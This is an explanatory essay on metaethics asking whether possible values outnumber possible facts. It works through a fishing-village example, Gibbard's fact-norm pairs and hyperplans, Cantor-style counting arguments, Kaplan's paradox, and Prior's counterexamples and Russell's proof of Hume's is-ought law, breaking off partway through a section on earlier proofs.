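# Is the space of possible values larger than the space of facts?

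## What the claim says

The claim is that there are more possible values than possible facts. It takes a side in an old dispute about how values relate to ordinary facts. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know. According to the claim, someone could know every physical and mental fact about the world, and more than one coherent set of values would still fit what they knew. Each way the facts could be therefore splits into several possibilities, one for each set of values that fits it.

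Suppose the people of a fishing village ask whether their fishing is wrong. They don't know whether fish feel pain or whether the village would go hungry without fishing. They also disagree about values. Some hold system H, which counts only human interests, so fishing is never wrong. Others hold system S, which counts all suffering but puts human hunger first, so fishing is wrong only if fish feel pain and nobody would go hungry without it. The two unknown facts make four possible cases, and H and S give different verdicts only in the case where fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat. If the villagers learn that this is their case, both sides will be right about the two facts but still disagree about whether the fishing is wrong.

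### The basic terms

Descriptive claims are about how things are, while normative claims are about what is good or what ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* gives the example of someone fond of Dr. Pepper, whose claim "I've had two already" is descriptive but whose claim "I shouldn't drink another" is normative, because it bears directly on what to do. The entry also counts claims about virtue and beauty as normative, since they raise much the same puzzles.

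The border between facts and values is not sharp. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin imagines asking economists which statements are value judgments. He expects nearly all of them to include the claim that a more equal distribution of income is more just, and hardly any to include a comparison between Gini coefficients, a standard measure of inequality. But he expects them to split over the statement that people with less than $5 a day live in poverty. Mongin adds that philosophers have produced no fully convincing account of where the border lies.

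One way around the difficulty is to leave out the doubtful words. A *factual possibility* is a complete way things could be, described without any word for good, bad, right or ought. The description gives incomes but leaves out the word "poverty", and in the village example "hungry" has to mean a shortage of food that a doctor could measure. A philosopher who thinks that cruelty is a plain fact about some acts will object that a description without the word "cruel" is incomplete, and that the gap between facts and values comes from the restricted vocabulary. Defenders of the claim can answer that the description keeps everything that made the act cruel, including the pain, the intention and the enjoyment. It is still fair to ask whether the description lacks anything besides a verdict, since the definition leaves this open.

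A *value system* is a complete rule that ranks or judges every factual possibility. H and S as stated judge only one practice in one village, so each is a small part of a value system. A *combined possibility* pairs one factual possibility with one value system. In one combined possibility, for example, the fish feel pain, nobody would go hungry, and S is correct. A villager who is sure of the facts but cannot decide between H and S has *moral uncertainty*, which is doubt about which value system is correct.

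*Coherent* means free of contradictions and of preferences that conflict with one another. A villager who prefers fishing to farming, farming to trading, and trading to fishing has incoherent preferences, because none of the three is her best option. A rule that ranked the world higher the more its fish suffered might be perfectly coherent, though almost nobody would call it reasonable or right.

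"Possible" also has more than one sense. Something is a *conceptual possibility* if a person who understands the words can suppose it without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a flat earth. The earth is not flat, but no conceptual truth rules out its being flat. A *metaphysical possibility* is something that could have been the case, given the natures of things, and this class may be narrower. For example, a person who understands the word "water" can suppose without contradiction that water is not H2O. But if water is H2O, then on the usual view nothing with a different chemical make-up could have been water.

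The same may go for value. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the concept of badness cannot just be the concept of painfulness, because someone who fully grasps both can still ask, "It's painful, but is it bad?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the property of badness might still be the property of painfulness, just as water is H2O. So H and S could both be conceptually possible even if only one of them could really have been correct. The claim is strongest when it is about conceptual possibility, where it may be compatible with supervenience, the thesis that two situations cannot differ in value without differing in some fact.

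### Hume's remark and Wittgenstein's book

The usual starting point is a remark by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. He ends *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), with a complaint about other writers on morals. They begin by discussing the existence of God or human affairs in sentences that contain "is" and "is not", then switch without notice to sentences that all contain "ought" or "ought not". Hume wants them to explain "what seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others". According to Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, he seems to mean that nobody can deduce a conclusion containing moral words from premises that contain none. Proving this principle takes some care.

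Just before this, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact we call its vice. The reader finds passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice. Hume thinks the reader can find it only by looking inward, where there is a feeling of disapproval.

Ludwig Wittgenstein took the point further in a talk that the Ludwig Wittgenstein Project dates to 17 November 1929, given to a Cambridge society called the Heretics. In *Lecture on Ethics*, Wittgenstein (1965) imagines an omniscient person writing a book that records every movement of every body and every state of mind of every human being who ever lived. He says the book would contain no ethical judgment and nothing that logically implied one. In it, a murder would be on the same level as the falling of a stone. Because the book records states of mind, it would include the disapproval that Hume found in the observer's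 breast, but only as another fact. Wittgenstein says that a state of mind, considered as a describable fact, is not good or bad in any ethical sense.

He does let some uses of "good" and "right" into the book. The right road to Grantchester is the one that gets you there soonest, and a good runner covers a certain distance in a certain time. These are judgments of *relative* value, which can be restated as plain facts. He identifies the other kind by asking what happens when the person doesn't care. If a man says he plays tennis badly and doesn't want to play better, there is no more to say. But if he has told an outrageous lie and says he doesn't want to behave better, the answer is that he ought to want to. In the village, "that is the wrong net for herring" belongs in the book, but "fishing is wrong", as the villagers mean it, does not.

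Wittgenstein would have agreed that the complete description implies no verdict on the fishing, though he would have denied that H and S are rival answers that both make sense. He thought that talk of absolute value was nonsense by its very nature, so on his view the book leaves no intelligible question unanswered.

### Three readings of "larger"

The claim that the space of values is larger than the space of facts can mean at least three things, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

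On the *openness* reading, a complete description of the world is compatible with more than one coherent value system. Hume's remark and Wittgenstein's book are both relevant to this reading. On the *counting* reading, there are more value systems than factual possibilities. On the *reach* reading, value systems apply to situations nobody has met or imagined. For example, a rule about suffering covers creatures that no one has thought of yet.

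Any of these can hold without the others. The village example shows how openness can hold without counting. If H and S were the only two value systems and the four cases the only factual possibilities, there would be fewer systems than cases, but both systems would still fit every case. Counting can also hold without openness. A true-or-false quiz with three questions has eight possible answer sheets, but the facts make exactly one of them correct. Similarly, there could be far more rules than worlds even if the full description of a world entailed which rule was right.

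Reach can hold even if both other claims fail. Suppose that only one value system were coherent, say a rule on which less pain is always better, and that there were many factual possibilities for it to rank. The facts would then leave no question of value open, and there would be only one value system to count. The rule would still rank a world full of animals nobody has heard of. Reach doesn't support the idea that values outnumber facts, because it compares values only with the situations people know about, a much smaller set than all the ways things could be. It also follows from the definition, since a complete rule judges everything. But one can doubt whether anybody's actual values amount to a complete rule. Two villagers might still disagree after learning all the facts, even if each had only a list of verdicts on familiar cases and no idea what to think about a new one.

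### What people value and what is valuable

The claim concerns what is in fact good or valuable. *Value and Valuation*, an encyclopedia article, notes that people use "values" both for this and for what someone values or thinks good. "American values", for example, means what Americans think good. That a person values something is a psychological fact, so it is part of the factual possibility, like any other fact.

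The economist Robin Hanson rejects the separation between values and facts. In *Values Are Facts* he lists three kinds of value: the utilities that best fit a creature's actions, the values that best fit its attitudes towards actions, and a community's norms of approval and disapproval. He argues that all three are facts, and that people can learn about them as they learn about anything else. He is not sure what anyone could mean by "true real values" that have no connection with these. One commenter replied that Hanson seemed to be confusing facts about which values people have with facts about what is really valuable.

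The reader is right on this point. Suppose nine villagers in ten approve of fishing. H villagers and S villagers can agree on the poll and on how the village came to feel as it does. The woman who thinks fishing is wrong accepts the count but believes the majority is mistaken. Hanson's practical advice still holds, since behaviour, history and other people's intuitions are all good evidence of what people value. His challenge also still holds, in a way. Someone who says she means more than an attitude needs to explain what more there is, and philosophers give very different explanations.

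### Basic and derived values

On the face of it, some values depend on facts and some do not. A *basic* value is one a person holds whatever the facts turn out to be. A *derived* value follows from a basic value together with facts. For example, when an S villager says "we should stop fishing", that value is derived, because the villager would take it back on learning that fish feel nothing.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that anyone who rests moral views on principles must have some basic ones. *Cohen on facts and principles* (Bertram 2003) sets out the argument in three premises. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does. Second, that explanation includes a deeper principle, which a person could keep after giving up the fact. Third, the search for deeper principles soon ends at one that depends on no fact. In the village, the pain of fish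 supports the ban because of a deeper principle, roughly that one should not cause suffering unless people would otherwise go hungry. Someone who decided that fish feel nothing would drop the ban but keep the principle.

Some readers of Bertram's post objected that a principle can exist only where creatures have evolved that can hold it, so every principle depends on at least that fact. Bertram suggested building a condition into the principle, so that it tells agents what to do if they are in a world where doing it is possible. Another objection was that justification also runs from particular verdicts people are sure of to general principles. Bertram answered that Cohen is describing the structure that moral beliefs must have, however people arrived at them. This seems a good answer to anyone who accepts that moral judgment applies general principles. Moral particularists deny that it does,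 and Bertram grants that the argument is of limited interest to them.

Cohen's argument is also too weak to establish the claim. If it works, it shows that a person's values rest on something that no fact supports, but not that two people could coherently rest their values on different things. Bertram himself wonders whether basic principles might have the same status as truths of logic, in which case there might be only one coherent set of them.

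### Realism, expressivism and a stronger claim

Nothing said so far depends on whether any value system is correct. *Moral realism* is the view that some normative claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can accept openness and hold that H and S are both conceivable, that at most one of them is correct, and that facts about fish and food do not entail which. Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that moral claims are attempts to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. They can accept that H and S are both conceivable and hold that neither is correct.

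*Expressivism* is the view that normative claims express plans or attitudes and do not describe the world. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard recalls that his first version took normative assertions to express a state of "accepting a system of norms". This differs from Hanson's view, because the villager who calls fishing wrong is voicing her opposition to it, whereas a psychologist who writes down that the villager opposes it is reporting a fact. An expressivist can easily explain openness, since a person can know everything and still have to settle on a plan. Hume's gap is weak evidence for views of this family, although many philosophers, as Philosophy Now observes, have taken it as support. A realist also expects the gap if normative truths are further truths that descriptive ones do not entail.

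In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane defends a stronger kind of openness, on which even the normative facts leave something unsettled. He starts with a line that crosses two others so that the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees. The two lines must meet in Euclidean geometry but need not in hyperbolic geometry. As a question of pure mathematics, there is nothing more to find out except which sort of line the speaker had in mind. If there are likewise several concepts resembling "ought", each true of different acts and none of them privileged, a villager might know that she ought to stop fishing and also that she ought*, by a rival concept, to carry on. Clarke-Doane argues that, unlike the geometer, she still has a question left, because she has to decide whether to fish and no further fact will decide it for her. A realist may reply that once she knows what she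 ought to do she has her answer, and that a newly invented word gives her no reason to hesitate.

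## A model of the space, and how large it is

Allan Gibbard modeled moral thinking using combinations of possibilities, first in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) and then, with changes, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). In the 1990 version, a judgment rules out some combinations of facts and norms, and its content is the set of combinations that remain. With this model, we can state openness exactly and ask how many value systems there are.

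### Eight pairs in the village

The village has four factual possibilities and two value systems, H and S, which makes eight pairs. The table gives the verdict on fishing for each pair.

| Factual possibility | H is correct | S is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fish feel pain, and there is plenty else to eat | not wrong | **wrong** |
| Fish feel pain, and people would go hungry without fishing | not wrong | not wrong |
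| Fish feel nothing, and there is plenty else to eat | not wrong | not wrong |
| Fish feel nothing, and people would go hungry without fishing | not wrong | not wrong |

"Fishing is wrong" holds at only one of the eight pairs. A villager who accepts it rules out the other seven, so she takes a position on the fish, the food supply and the choice between H and S.

"Fish feel pain" holds at the four pairs in the top two rows. It is purely factual because whether it holds at a pair depends only on the row, not on whether the system is H or S. A judgment is purely normative if only the system matters. An example is the principle that it would be wrong to fish in any case where fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat. This holds at all four pairs in the S column, including the ones where fish feel nothing, because under S it would still be wrong to fish if they did feel pain and there was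 plenty else to eat.

Most judgments are neither purely factual nor purely normative. A judgment can keep or rule out each of the eight pairs, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible judgments. Sixteen are purely factual and four are purely normative. The judgment that rules out nothing and the one that rules out everything are in both groups, so the remaining 238 are mixed. Many of these would be awkward to put into words, but they include everyday moral verdicts such as "fishing is wrong".

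The model also solves a problem about logic. *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 1993) illustrates the problem with this argument: It is wrong to kill; if it is wrong to kill, it is wrong to pay someone to kill; so it is wrong to pay someone to kill. The argument is obviously valid. But early expressivists thought that people use "wrong" to express disapproval, and a person can accept the "if" sentence without disapproving of killing. On this view, the word seems to change its meaning halfway through the argument.

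Pairs avoid this problem. Read as a claim about the village's actual case, "if fish feel pain, fishing is wrong" holds at five pairs, the four where fish feel nothing and the one where fishing is wrong. "Fish feel pain" holds at four. Both premises hold only at the pair where fishing is wrong, so anyone who accepts them has already ruled out every pair at which the conclusion fails. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that this works within its limits.

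### Hyperplans

In 2003 Gibbard replaced systems of norms with *hyperplans*. An ordinary plan covers a few situations that someone expects to face, but a hyperplan covers every occasion on which anybody could have a choice, and it either permits or forbids each option. *Modeling with Hyperplans* (Yalcin 2022) treats a hyperplan as a mathematical function. The input is a situation, which consists of a possible world, a person in it and a time. The output is the set of permitted options, which is never empty.

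Suppose a villager in any of the four cases can either fish or stay ashore. In each case a hyperplan can permit only fishing, only staying ashore, or both, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 hyperplans for the four cases. If neither H nor S ever requires anyone to fish, H is the hyperplan that permits both options in every case. S differs from H only when fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat, in which case it permits only staying ashore.

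A hyperplan permits or forbids fishing only in a given situation. As Yalcin explains, a villager thinks she ought to stay ashore if, for every pair ⟨c, h⟩ she hasn't ruled out, staying ashore is the only option that the hyperplan h permits in the situation c. Her verdict therefore depends on what she believes about fish as well as on her values.

Hyperplans cover other people's choices too. A miller who will never go to sea can think that the fishermen ought to stop. On Gibbard's account, he is deciding what to do if he were in a fisherman's position.

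The word "plan" is a little misleading here, because deciding what to do is not the same as judging what one ought to do. Yalcin imagines walking over to a couch and deciding to step off with his left foot. He doesn't think he *ought* to use his left foot, since the right would have done just as well. In his reply in the same collection, Gibbard accepts the distinction. He says he has mostly given up talk of plans and prefers to speak of what people permit, forbid and require themselves to do.

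Gibbard also wanted a plan to be something a person could follow. He thinks "Buy low, sell high" fails because people can't recognise the low point when they are at it. By that standard S fails too, because nobody in a boat can tell whether fish feel pain. A villager would need a rule about what to do given her evidence. Yalcin suggests that hyperplans should take a body of information as input, and that a person's state of mind should consist of two separate lists, one of the situations she might be in and one of the hyperplans she hasn't rejected. Gibbard accepts this for someone judging his own immediate choice, but not for an observer judging someone else's.

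Pairs can also record how a person's beliefs about facts and values are linked. Suppose a villager learnt from one teacher both that fish feel pain and that S is correct, and she thinks he was either right about both or wrong about both. She leaves open only pain with S and no pain with H. Separate lists of facts and values can't record this, because they would also allow pain with H. A value system such as S only has to judge every factual possibility, and need not be a rule that anyone could follow in practice.

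A ranking of outcomes yields a hyperplan if we permit whichever available option leads to the best outcome. But some hyperplans don't come from any ranking, such as one that follows a villager's circular preferences among fishing, farming and trading.

### Is one of the pairs the actual one?

A realist will say that one pair is actual. It combines the way things are with the correct value system, and a villager who has ruled it out has made a mistake. An expressivist will say that only the factual half of a pair can be actual, because there is an actual world but, as Yalcin puts it, no "actual hyperplan". On this view, a villager who rules out the H column has decided what to permit and what to forbid, rather than discovered which column she is in.

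The pairs are compatible with both readings. Sinnott-Armstrong compares them with a theory of causation on which believing that one event causes another is ruling out certain combinations of causal laws and non-causal events. A person could accept that theory and still think that causes are a real part of the world. He concludes that anything expressivist in Gibbard's view must come from what Gibbard adds to the pairs. He finds two additions: Gibbard denies that normative judgments are true or false, and he claims that accepting a norm involves being motivated by it.

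Sinnott-Armstrong thinks both claims cause trouble. If normative judgments aren't true or false, it is unclear what is wrong with inconsistent ones. Gibbard answered in 1990 that people who contradict themselves can't get others to take their claims seriously, so they drop out of a discussion they need. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that the audience may not notice, and that he doesn't stop talking to his boss just because his boss's views are inconsistent. He challenges the claim about motivation with the example of a man who believes he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities. The man is sure he won't be caught and won't feel guilty, and he has no motivation to report it.

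Gibbard later answered this sort of case, in a passage Yalcin quotes, by saying that such a person is of more than one mind, and that the part of him that decides what to do doesn't really think he ought to report the money. This is surely true of some people, but it is hard to see what would count against it, because any failure to act can be attributed to a part of the mind that disagreed.

The two readings have moved closer together. Gibbard wrote in 2006 that a fully consistent planner would use concepts that work much as non-naturalists expect normative concepts to work. Non-naturalists are realists who think that normative facts are not of the kind that science studies. *Is Gibbard a Realist?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2005) reports that he claims to have bridged the gap between the two sides. Pettit (2006), in *On Thinking How to Live*, goes through the same construction stage by stage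 and finds that its more natural lesson is not expressivist.

Both sides can use the same pairs to count the possible values, so it doesn't matter much here who is right about this. The realist with most reason to object thinks that the wrongness of fishing is one more fact about the world, like the times of trains, so a complete world already includes a verdict and the second component is unnecessary. But she can leave the verdicts out of her description, as the definition of a factual possibility requires, and then ask how many sets of verdicts would fit what is left.

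### Whether free pairing begs the question

The village has eight pairs because we multiplied four by two. Gibbard's model does the same on a larger scale, pairing every hyperplan with every world. Allowing every pairing already assumes openness, so the model can't be an argument for it.

A list of combinations can include some that are impossible, as triangles show. A triangle's sides are either all equal or not, and so are its angles, which makes four combinations on paper. But in Euclidean geometry a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so two of the four are impossible, although someone new to geometry might not see why. A person who thinks that the facts entail S can likewise say that all four pairs in the H column contain a hidden contradiction, and cross them out. Her model, in which "Fishing is wrong" is a purely factual claim that is true in one case out of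 four, is as tidy as the one with eight pairs.

One reason to accept free pairing is that, as Yalcin notes in setting out the model, a person can have made up her mind completely about how things are and still be undecided about what to do. This is some evidence that the answers she is considering are all coherent, but it isn't very strong, because people can also be undecided about a mathematical statement that later turns out to contradict itself.

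The model provides a clear way to state the disagreement. Openness is true if at least one factual possibility belongs to two or more coherent pairs. People who reject openness need to give a reason for ruling out pairs until each factual possibility has at most one left.

### Counting the rankings

If we cross nothing out, H and S are only two of many ways to judge four situations. A value system can rank the situations from best to worst in 24 ways without ties, because there are four candidates for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. Allowing ties raises the total to 75, made up of 1 ranking with all four situations tied, 14 with two levels, 36 with three and 24 with four.

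Ten yes-or-no facts give 2^10 = 1,024 possible situations, which can be put in strict order in 1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 × ... × 1 ways, or about 5.4 × 10^2,639. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Picking out one situation takes ten yes-or-no answers, while picking out one ranking takes about 8,770.

| Situations | Factual claims | Strict rankings | Rankings with ties |
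|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | about 5.4 × 10^2,639 | about 4 × 10^2,802 |

The table has a column for factual claims because "possible facts" can mean either complete situations or single claims about how things are, such as "fish feel pain". A factual claim is true in some situations and false in the rest. If we count claims that are true in exactly the same situations as one claim, there is one factual claim for every set of situations, so four situations give sixteen claims. With two situations there are more claims than rankings, but rankings with ties outnumber claims once there are three situations, and strict rankings outnumber them once there are four.

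All these figures depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes. They also have little to do with value, because any list of two or more things can be put in at least as many orders as it has members. Ten books, for example, can be arranged on a shelf in 3,628,800 ways. Most of the possible rankings of outcomes follow no principle that anyone could recognise. That doesn't make the familiar ones unlikely to be correct, because counting the rankings doesn't establish how probable each one is.

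### When there are infinitely many situations

If a boat can be at any distance from the shore, there are infinitely many situations, so "more" has to be defined. Mathematicians use a definition Georg Cantor gave in the late nineteenth century, under which two collections are the same size if their members can be matched one to one with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since each whole number can be matched with its double.

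Cantor also proved that some infinite collections are larger than others, and his argument applies to values. Consider the simplest kind of value system, which approves of some situations and not of others. Suppose we match each situation w with a value system V(w). We can then construct a system, V*, that approves of each situation w exactly when V(w) does not. V* disagrees with every V(w) about w, so it is not matched with any situation. This works for any matching, so there are more value systems than situations.

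There are at least as many value systems as situations, because we can match each situation with the system that approves of it alone. There are in fact strictly more systems than situations, however many situations there are.

This proves the counting reading for complete situations, but the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to values. If we replace "V(w) approves of w" with "the claim C(w) is true in w", the same steps show that factual claims also outnumber situations. There are exactly as many systems of approvals as factual claims, because each system and each claim picks out a set of situations.

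When there are infinitely many situations, rankings don't outnumber sets of situations, though they did in the finite case. A ranking is a set of ordered pairs of situations, recording which are at least as good as which others. By a standard result of set theory, an infinite collection has no more ordered pairs than members, so it has no more sets of ordered pairs than sets of members.

There are also no fewer rankings than factual claims. We can divide an infinite collection of situations into pairs and fix the order of the pairs. Within each pair, either situation can come first. There are as many pairs as situations, so these yes-or-no choices alone produce as many rankings as there are sets of situations. So there are equally many rankings and factual claims over infinitely many situations. Giving each situation an exact numerical score doesn't change this.

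The counting reading is true if possible facts are complete situations, but false if they are factual claims and there are infinitely many situations. If value systems could rank factual claims as well as situations, there would be more value systems than factual claims. But there would be just as many possible properties of factual claims as value systems. One such property is being a claim that the mayor believes, and which claims have it is an ordinary fact about the mayor.

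### Kaplan's paradox

A complete factual possibility includes what everyone in it thinks and values. The philosopher David Kaplan found that this leads to a paradox. His *A Problem in Possible Worlds Semantics* (1995) is concerned with thoughts, and Lindström's *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* sets out Kaplan's argument step by step. The argument starts from a principle that Lindström calls plenitude. For any proposition, thinker and moment, it seems possible that the thinker is entertaining only that proposition at that moment.

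The same argument works for values. Take a villager called Ann, and consider what she values at noon on a certain day.

1. Suppose that any set of worlds could be exactly what Ann values at noon, so that she approves of the worlds in the set and of no others.
2. Then for every set of worlds there is a world in which she values exactly that set.
3. Different sets require different worlds, because in any one world only one set can be exactly what she values.
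4. So there are at least as many worlds as sets of worlds.
5. But Cantor's argument shows that there are more sets of worlds than worlds.

The last two steps contradict each other. If there were only four worlds, for example, there would be sixteen sets for Ann to value but only four worlds in which she could value them.

David Lewis, a leading defender of possible worlds, rejected the first step. He thought that some sets of worlds could not be the content of anyone's thought. This is plausible for values too, since most sets of worlds have no pattern that would let a mind single out their members. Kaplan replied that minds may well have such limits, but that logic alone should not rule out minds without them. He preferred to sort propositions into orders. A proposition about all the propositions of one order then belongs to a higher order, and no proposition can be about all propositions.

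Lindström thinks that Lewis's reply doesn't go far enough, because plenitude also leads to a version of the liar paradox, the puzzle raised by sentences like "This sentence is false." In terms of values, suppose that in some world Ann approves of exactly those worlds that she does not approve of when she is in them. If she approves of the world she is in, it fails her test, so she doesn't approve of it. If she doesn't approve of it, it passes, so she does. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such world. We can't explain this by saying that the set of worlds she approves of has no pattern, since a short sentence describes it. Lindström proposes that the range of "all propositions" depends on the context in which someone uses the phrase, which he considers less drastic than Kaplan's orders.

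On the counting reading, whichever solution is best, the value systems that Ann could hold at noon can't outnumber the worlds, because she needs a different world to hold each one in. If there are more value systems than worlds, she could never hold most of them. The values someone might hold are therefore no more numerous than the possible facts. Possible values outnumber possible facts only in the sense of rules for judging worlds, which include rules Ann could never hold.

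There may also be no definite number of possible worlds to compare anything with. If, for every infinite number, there could have been exactly that many things, then there are too many possible worlds to form a set, and Cantor's argument in its usual form does not apply to them.

### Value systems that someone could write down

The total also shrinks if we count only value systems that have a finite description. Every finite description in English is a string of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. We could list all the strings of one character, then all the strings of two, and so on, and every description would appear somewhere on the list. There are therefore no more descriptions than whole numbers, or in mathematical terms, only *countably many*. But if there are infinitely many situations, there are more value systems than whole numbers, so nearly all of them have no finite description.

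Facts are in the same position. In *Reducing Possible Worlds to Language*, Bricker argues that the usual proposals for treating talk about possible worlds as talk about pieces of language fail because there are more possible worlds than pieces of language to stand for them. So if we compare only the worlds and value systems that someone could describe in full, there are at most countably many of each, and there are no longer more value systems than worlds.

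Even with finitely many situations, most rankings would be useless to a person. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion situations, and recording a typical ranking of them would take nearly four gigabytes. People's actual values must be far simpler, or at least follow rules that are much shorter to state.

Openness needs only two value systems, and H and S can each be stated in a sentence. Others like them are easy to think of. One system might count a fish's pain a hundredth as much as a person's, another a thousandth, and so on without end. Each is short enough to explain to the whole village, so infinitely many value systems remain even if we exclude those that nobody could write down.

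## Why facts alone do not entail values

One way to rule out pairs in the model would be by logic. In the case where fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat, if a full description of the village logically entailed that fishing was wrong, H would contradict the facts and only S would be left. Hume thought that no such deduction was possible. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's rule in a 1949 book, but in a 1960 article he gave an apparent counterexample involving tea.

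### Prior's dilemma

*Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (Pigden 1989) gives a version of Prior's argument that starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either ... or" sentence is true if one of its halves is. That "either ... or" sentence, combined with the premise that tea-drinking is not common in England, entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

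Both arguments are valid. If the "either ... or" sentence is normative, the first argument gets a normative conclusion from a plain fact about tea. If it isn't, the second gets a normative conclusion from two non-normative premises. So Hume's rule seems to fail whichever way we classify the sentence.

The two arguments can't both have true premises, since tea-drinking can't be both common and not common. In 1961 J. M. Shorter complained that arguments like these are useless to anyone who wants to know what to do. That is true, but Hume's rule was supposed to cover all valid arguments, so a counterexample refutes it even if it has no practical use.

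Relevance logicians, who want the premises of an argument to bear on its conclusion, reject the step in the second argument. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, points out that the problem remains if the denial of a non-normative sentence is always non-normative too. Suppose the "either ... or" sentence is non-normative. Then so is its denial, which entails that it is not the case that New Zealanders ought to be shot. By Hume's rule this conclusion must be non-normative, and so must its denial. But its denial amounts to the claim that they ought to be shot, which is normative. Relevance logicians accept every step of this version. Their approach may still help, since Weiss (2024), in *A relevant framework for barriers to entailment*, notes that Hume's rule closely resembles their existing ban on deriving claims of necessity from premises that contain none.

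### Mavrodes's argument

In 1964 George Mavrodes found a counterexample that doesn't depend on "either ... or". Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". By this principle, if the villagers can't bring yesterday's herring back to life, it is not true that they ought to. The inference goes from a premise about what they can do to a conclusion about what they ought to do.

*How to Prove Hume's Law* (Russell, 2022) explains why it is not enough to reply that "it is not the case that they ought to" is only the absence of a normative claim. On the usual definition, something is permissible if it is not the case that it ought not to happen. The same principle then implies that whatever must happen is permissible. So if the tide must come in, it follows that it is permissible for it to come in, which is not worded as a negation.

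Russell thinks the rule needs an exception, which she models on the exception to a less controversial rule about words such as "I" and "here". David Lewis imagined two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. Each knows every truth that anyone can state without such words, but neither can work out from these truths which god he is. "I live on the coldest mountain" is true for one god and false for the other, so it can't follow from premises that are true for both. But each can infer "If I am a god, I live on a mountain" from the premise that all gods live on mountains. This conclusion contains "I", but if the premise is true, the conclusion is true for every speaker. Russell makes the same kind of exception for "ought".

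### Russell's proof

Russell's models are similar to Gibbard's pairs. Each model contains a set of possible worlds, one of which is marked as actual, and specifies which ordinary sentences are true in each world. At least one world counts as ideal, or "superb" in Russell's terms. Something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world, and is permissible if it is so in at least one.

A *shift* changes which worlds count as ideal and nothing else. A sentence is *normative* if it is true in some model and some shift of that model makes it false. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative, because it is true if they are shot in every ideal world, and a shift can make it false by counting a world where they are alive and well as ideal. A sentence is *descriptive* if no shift can make it false. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is descriptive, because a shift doesn't change how common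 tea-drinking is. A set of premises is descriptive if, whenever all of them are true, they all stay true under every shift.

The proof is short.

1. Take a descriptive set of premises and a normative conclusion.
2. Suppose there is a model in which the premises are true, and a shift of that model that makes the conclusion false.
3. The premises are still true after the shift, because they are descriptive.
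4. So the shifted model has true premises and a false conclusion.
5. An argument is valid only if there is no such model, so this argument is invalid.

The proof fails only if its second step has nothing to pick out. Russell's rule is therefore that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion is true in every shift of every model in which the premises are true.

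Prior's first argument falls under the "unless" clause. Its conclusion is normative, because a shift can make it false in a model where tea-drinking is not common. But wherever the premise is true, the part of the conclusion about tea makes the whole conclusion true, whichever worlds are ideal. His second argument is not a counterexample either, because its premises, taken together, are normative. They are all true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, and a shift can make that false.

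Mavrodes's argument also falls under the "unless" clause. If the herring don't come back to life in any possible world, then they don't come back to life in any ideal world, whichever worlds we choose as ideal. So no shift can make it true that the villagers ought to revive them.

The exception might seem to make the theorem trivial. If the premises are descriptive, the "unless" clause applies exactly when the argument is valid, since a conclusion that follows from the premises must be true wherever they are, including after every shift. Taken literally, then, Russell's theorem is that normative conclusions don't follow from descriptive premises unless they do. Her answer to critics who call the theorem trivial, which Humberstone quotes, is that Hume's rule was always an informal principle that people could grasp without training in mathematics, so the ease of the proof is no criticism.

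The proof shows that facts entail a normative conclusion exactly when that conclusion would be true, given those facts, whichever worlds were ideal. If two choices of ideal worlds lead to different verdicts, no description of the facts logically entails either verdict, so the facts leave the question open.

### The shift in the village

Suppose that fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat, which is the only case where H and S disagree. We can use a small model with two possible worlds, one where the villagers go on fishing and one where they stay ashore. At least one world has to be ideal, so there are three ways to choose the ideal worlds. S makes only the world where they stay ashore ideal, while H makes both ideal. A third system, which nobody in the village holds, makes only the world where they fish ideal.

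| Sentence | Only staying ashore is ideal (S) | Both are ideal (H) | Only fishing is ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish feel pain | true | true | true |
| The villagers ought to stay ashore | true | **false** | **false** |
| If fish feel pain, the villagers ought to stay ashore | true | **false** | **false** |
| Fish feel pain, or the villagers ought to stay ashore | true | true | true |

Switching from S to H changes the second sentence from true to false but doesn't affect the first, so the second doesn't follow from the first. Adding more facts, such as the length of the nets, the price of herring and the feelings of everyone in the village, wouldn't help, because they would be the same in every column.

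The third sentence, combined with the first, entails the S villager's conclusion. But a shift can make the third sentence false too, so it is a normative premise, and an H villager has no reason to accept it. The fourth sentence follows from the first, but it doesn't support the S villager's conclusion, because it is true whether or not she ought to stay ashore.

### Earlier proofs

Three earlier proofs dealt with Prior's examples in different ways, and each had a drawback that Russell's avoids. In 1989 Pigden argued that the problem had nothing to do with morality. For example, "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs." We could replace "hedgehogs" with any other noun and the argument would still be valid.

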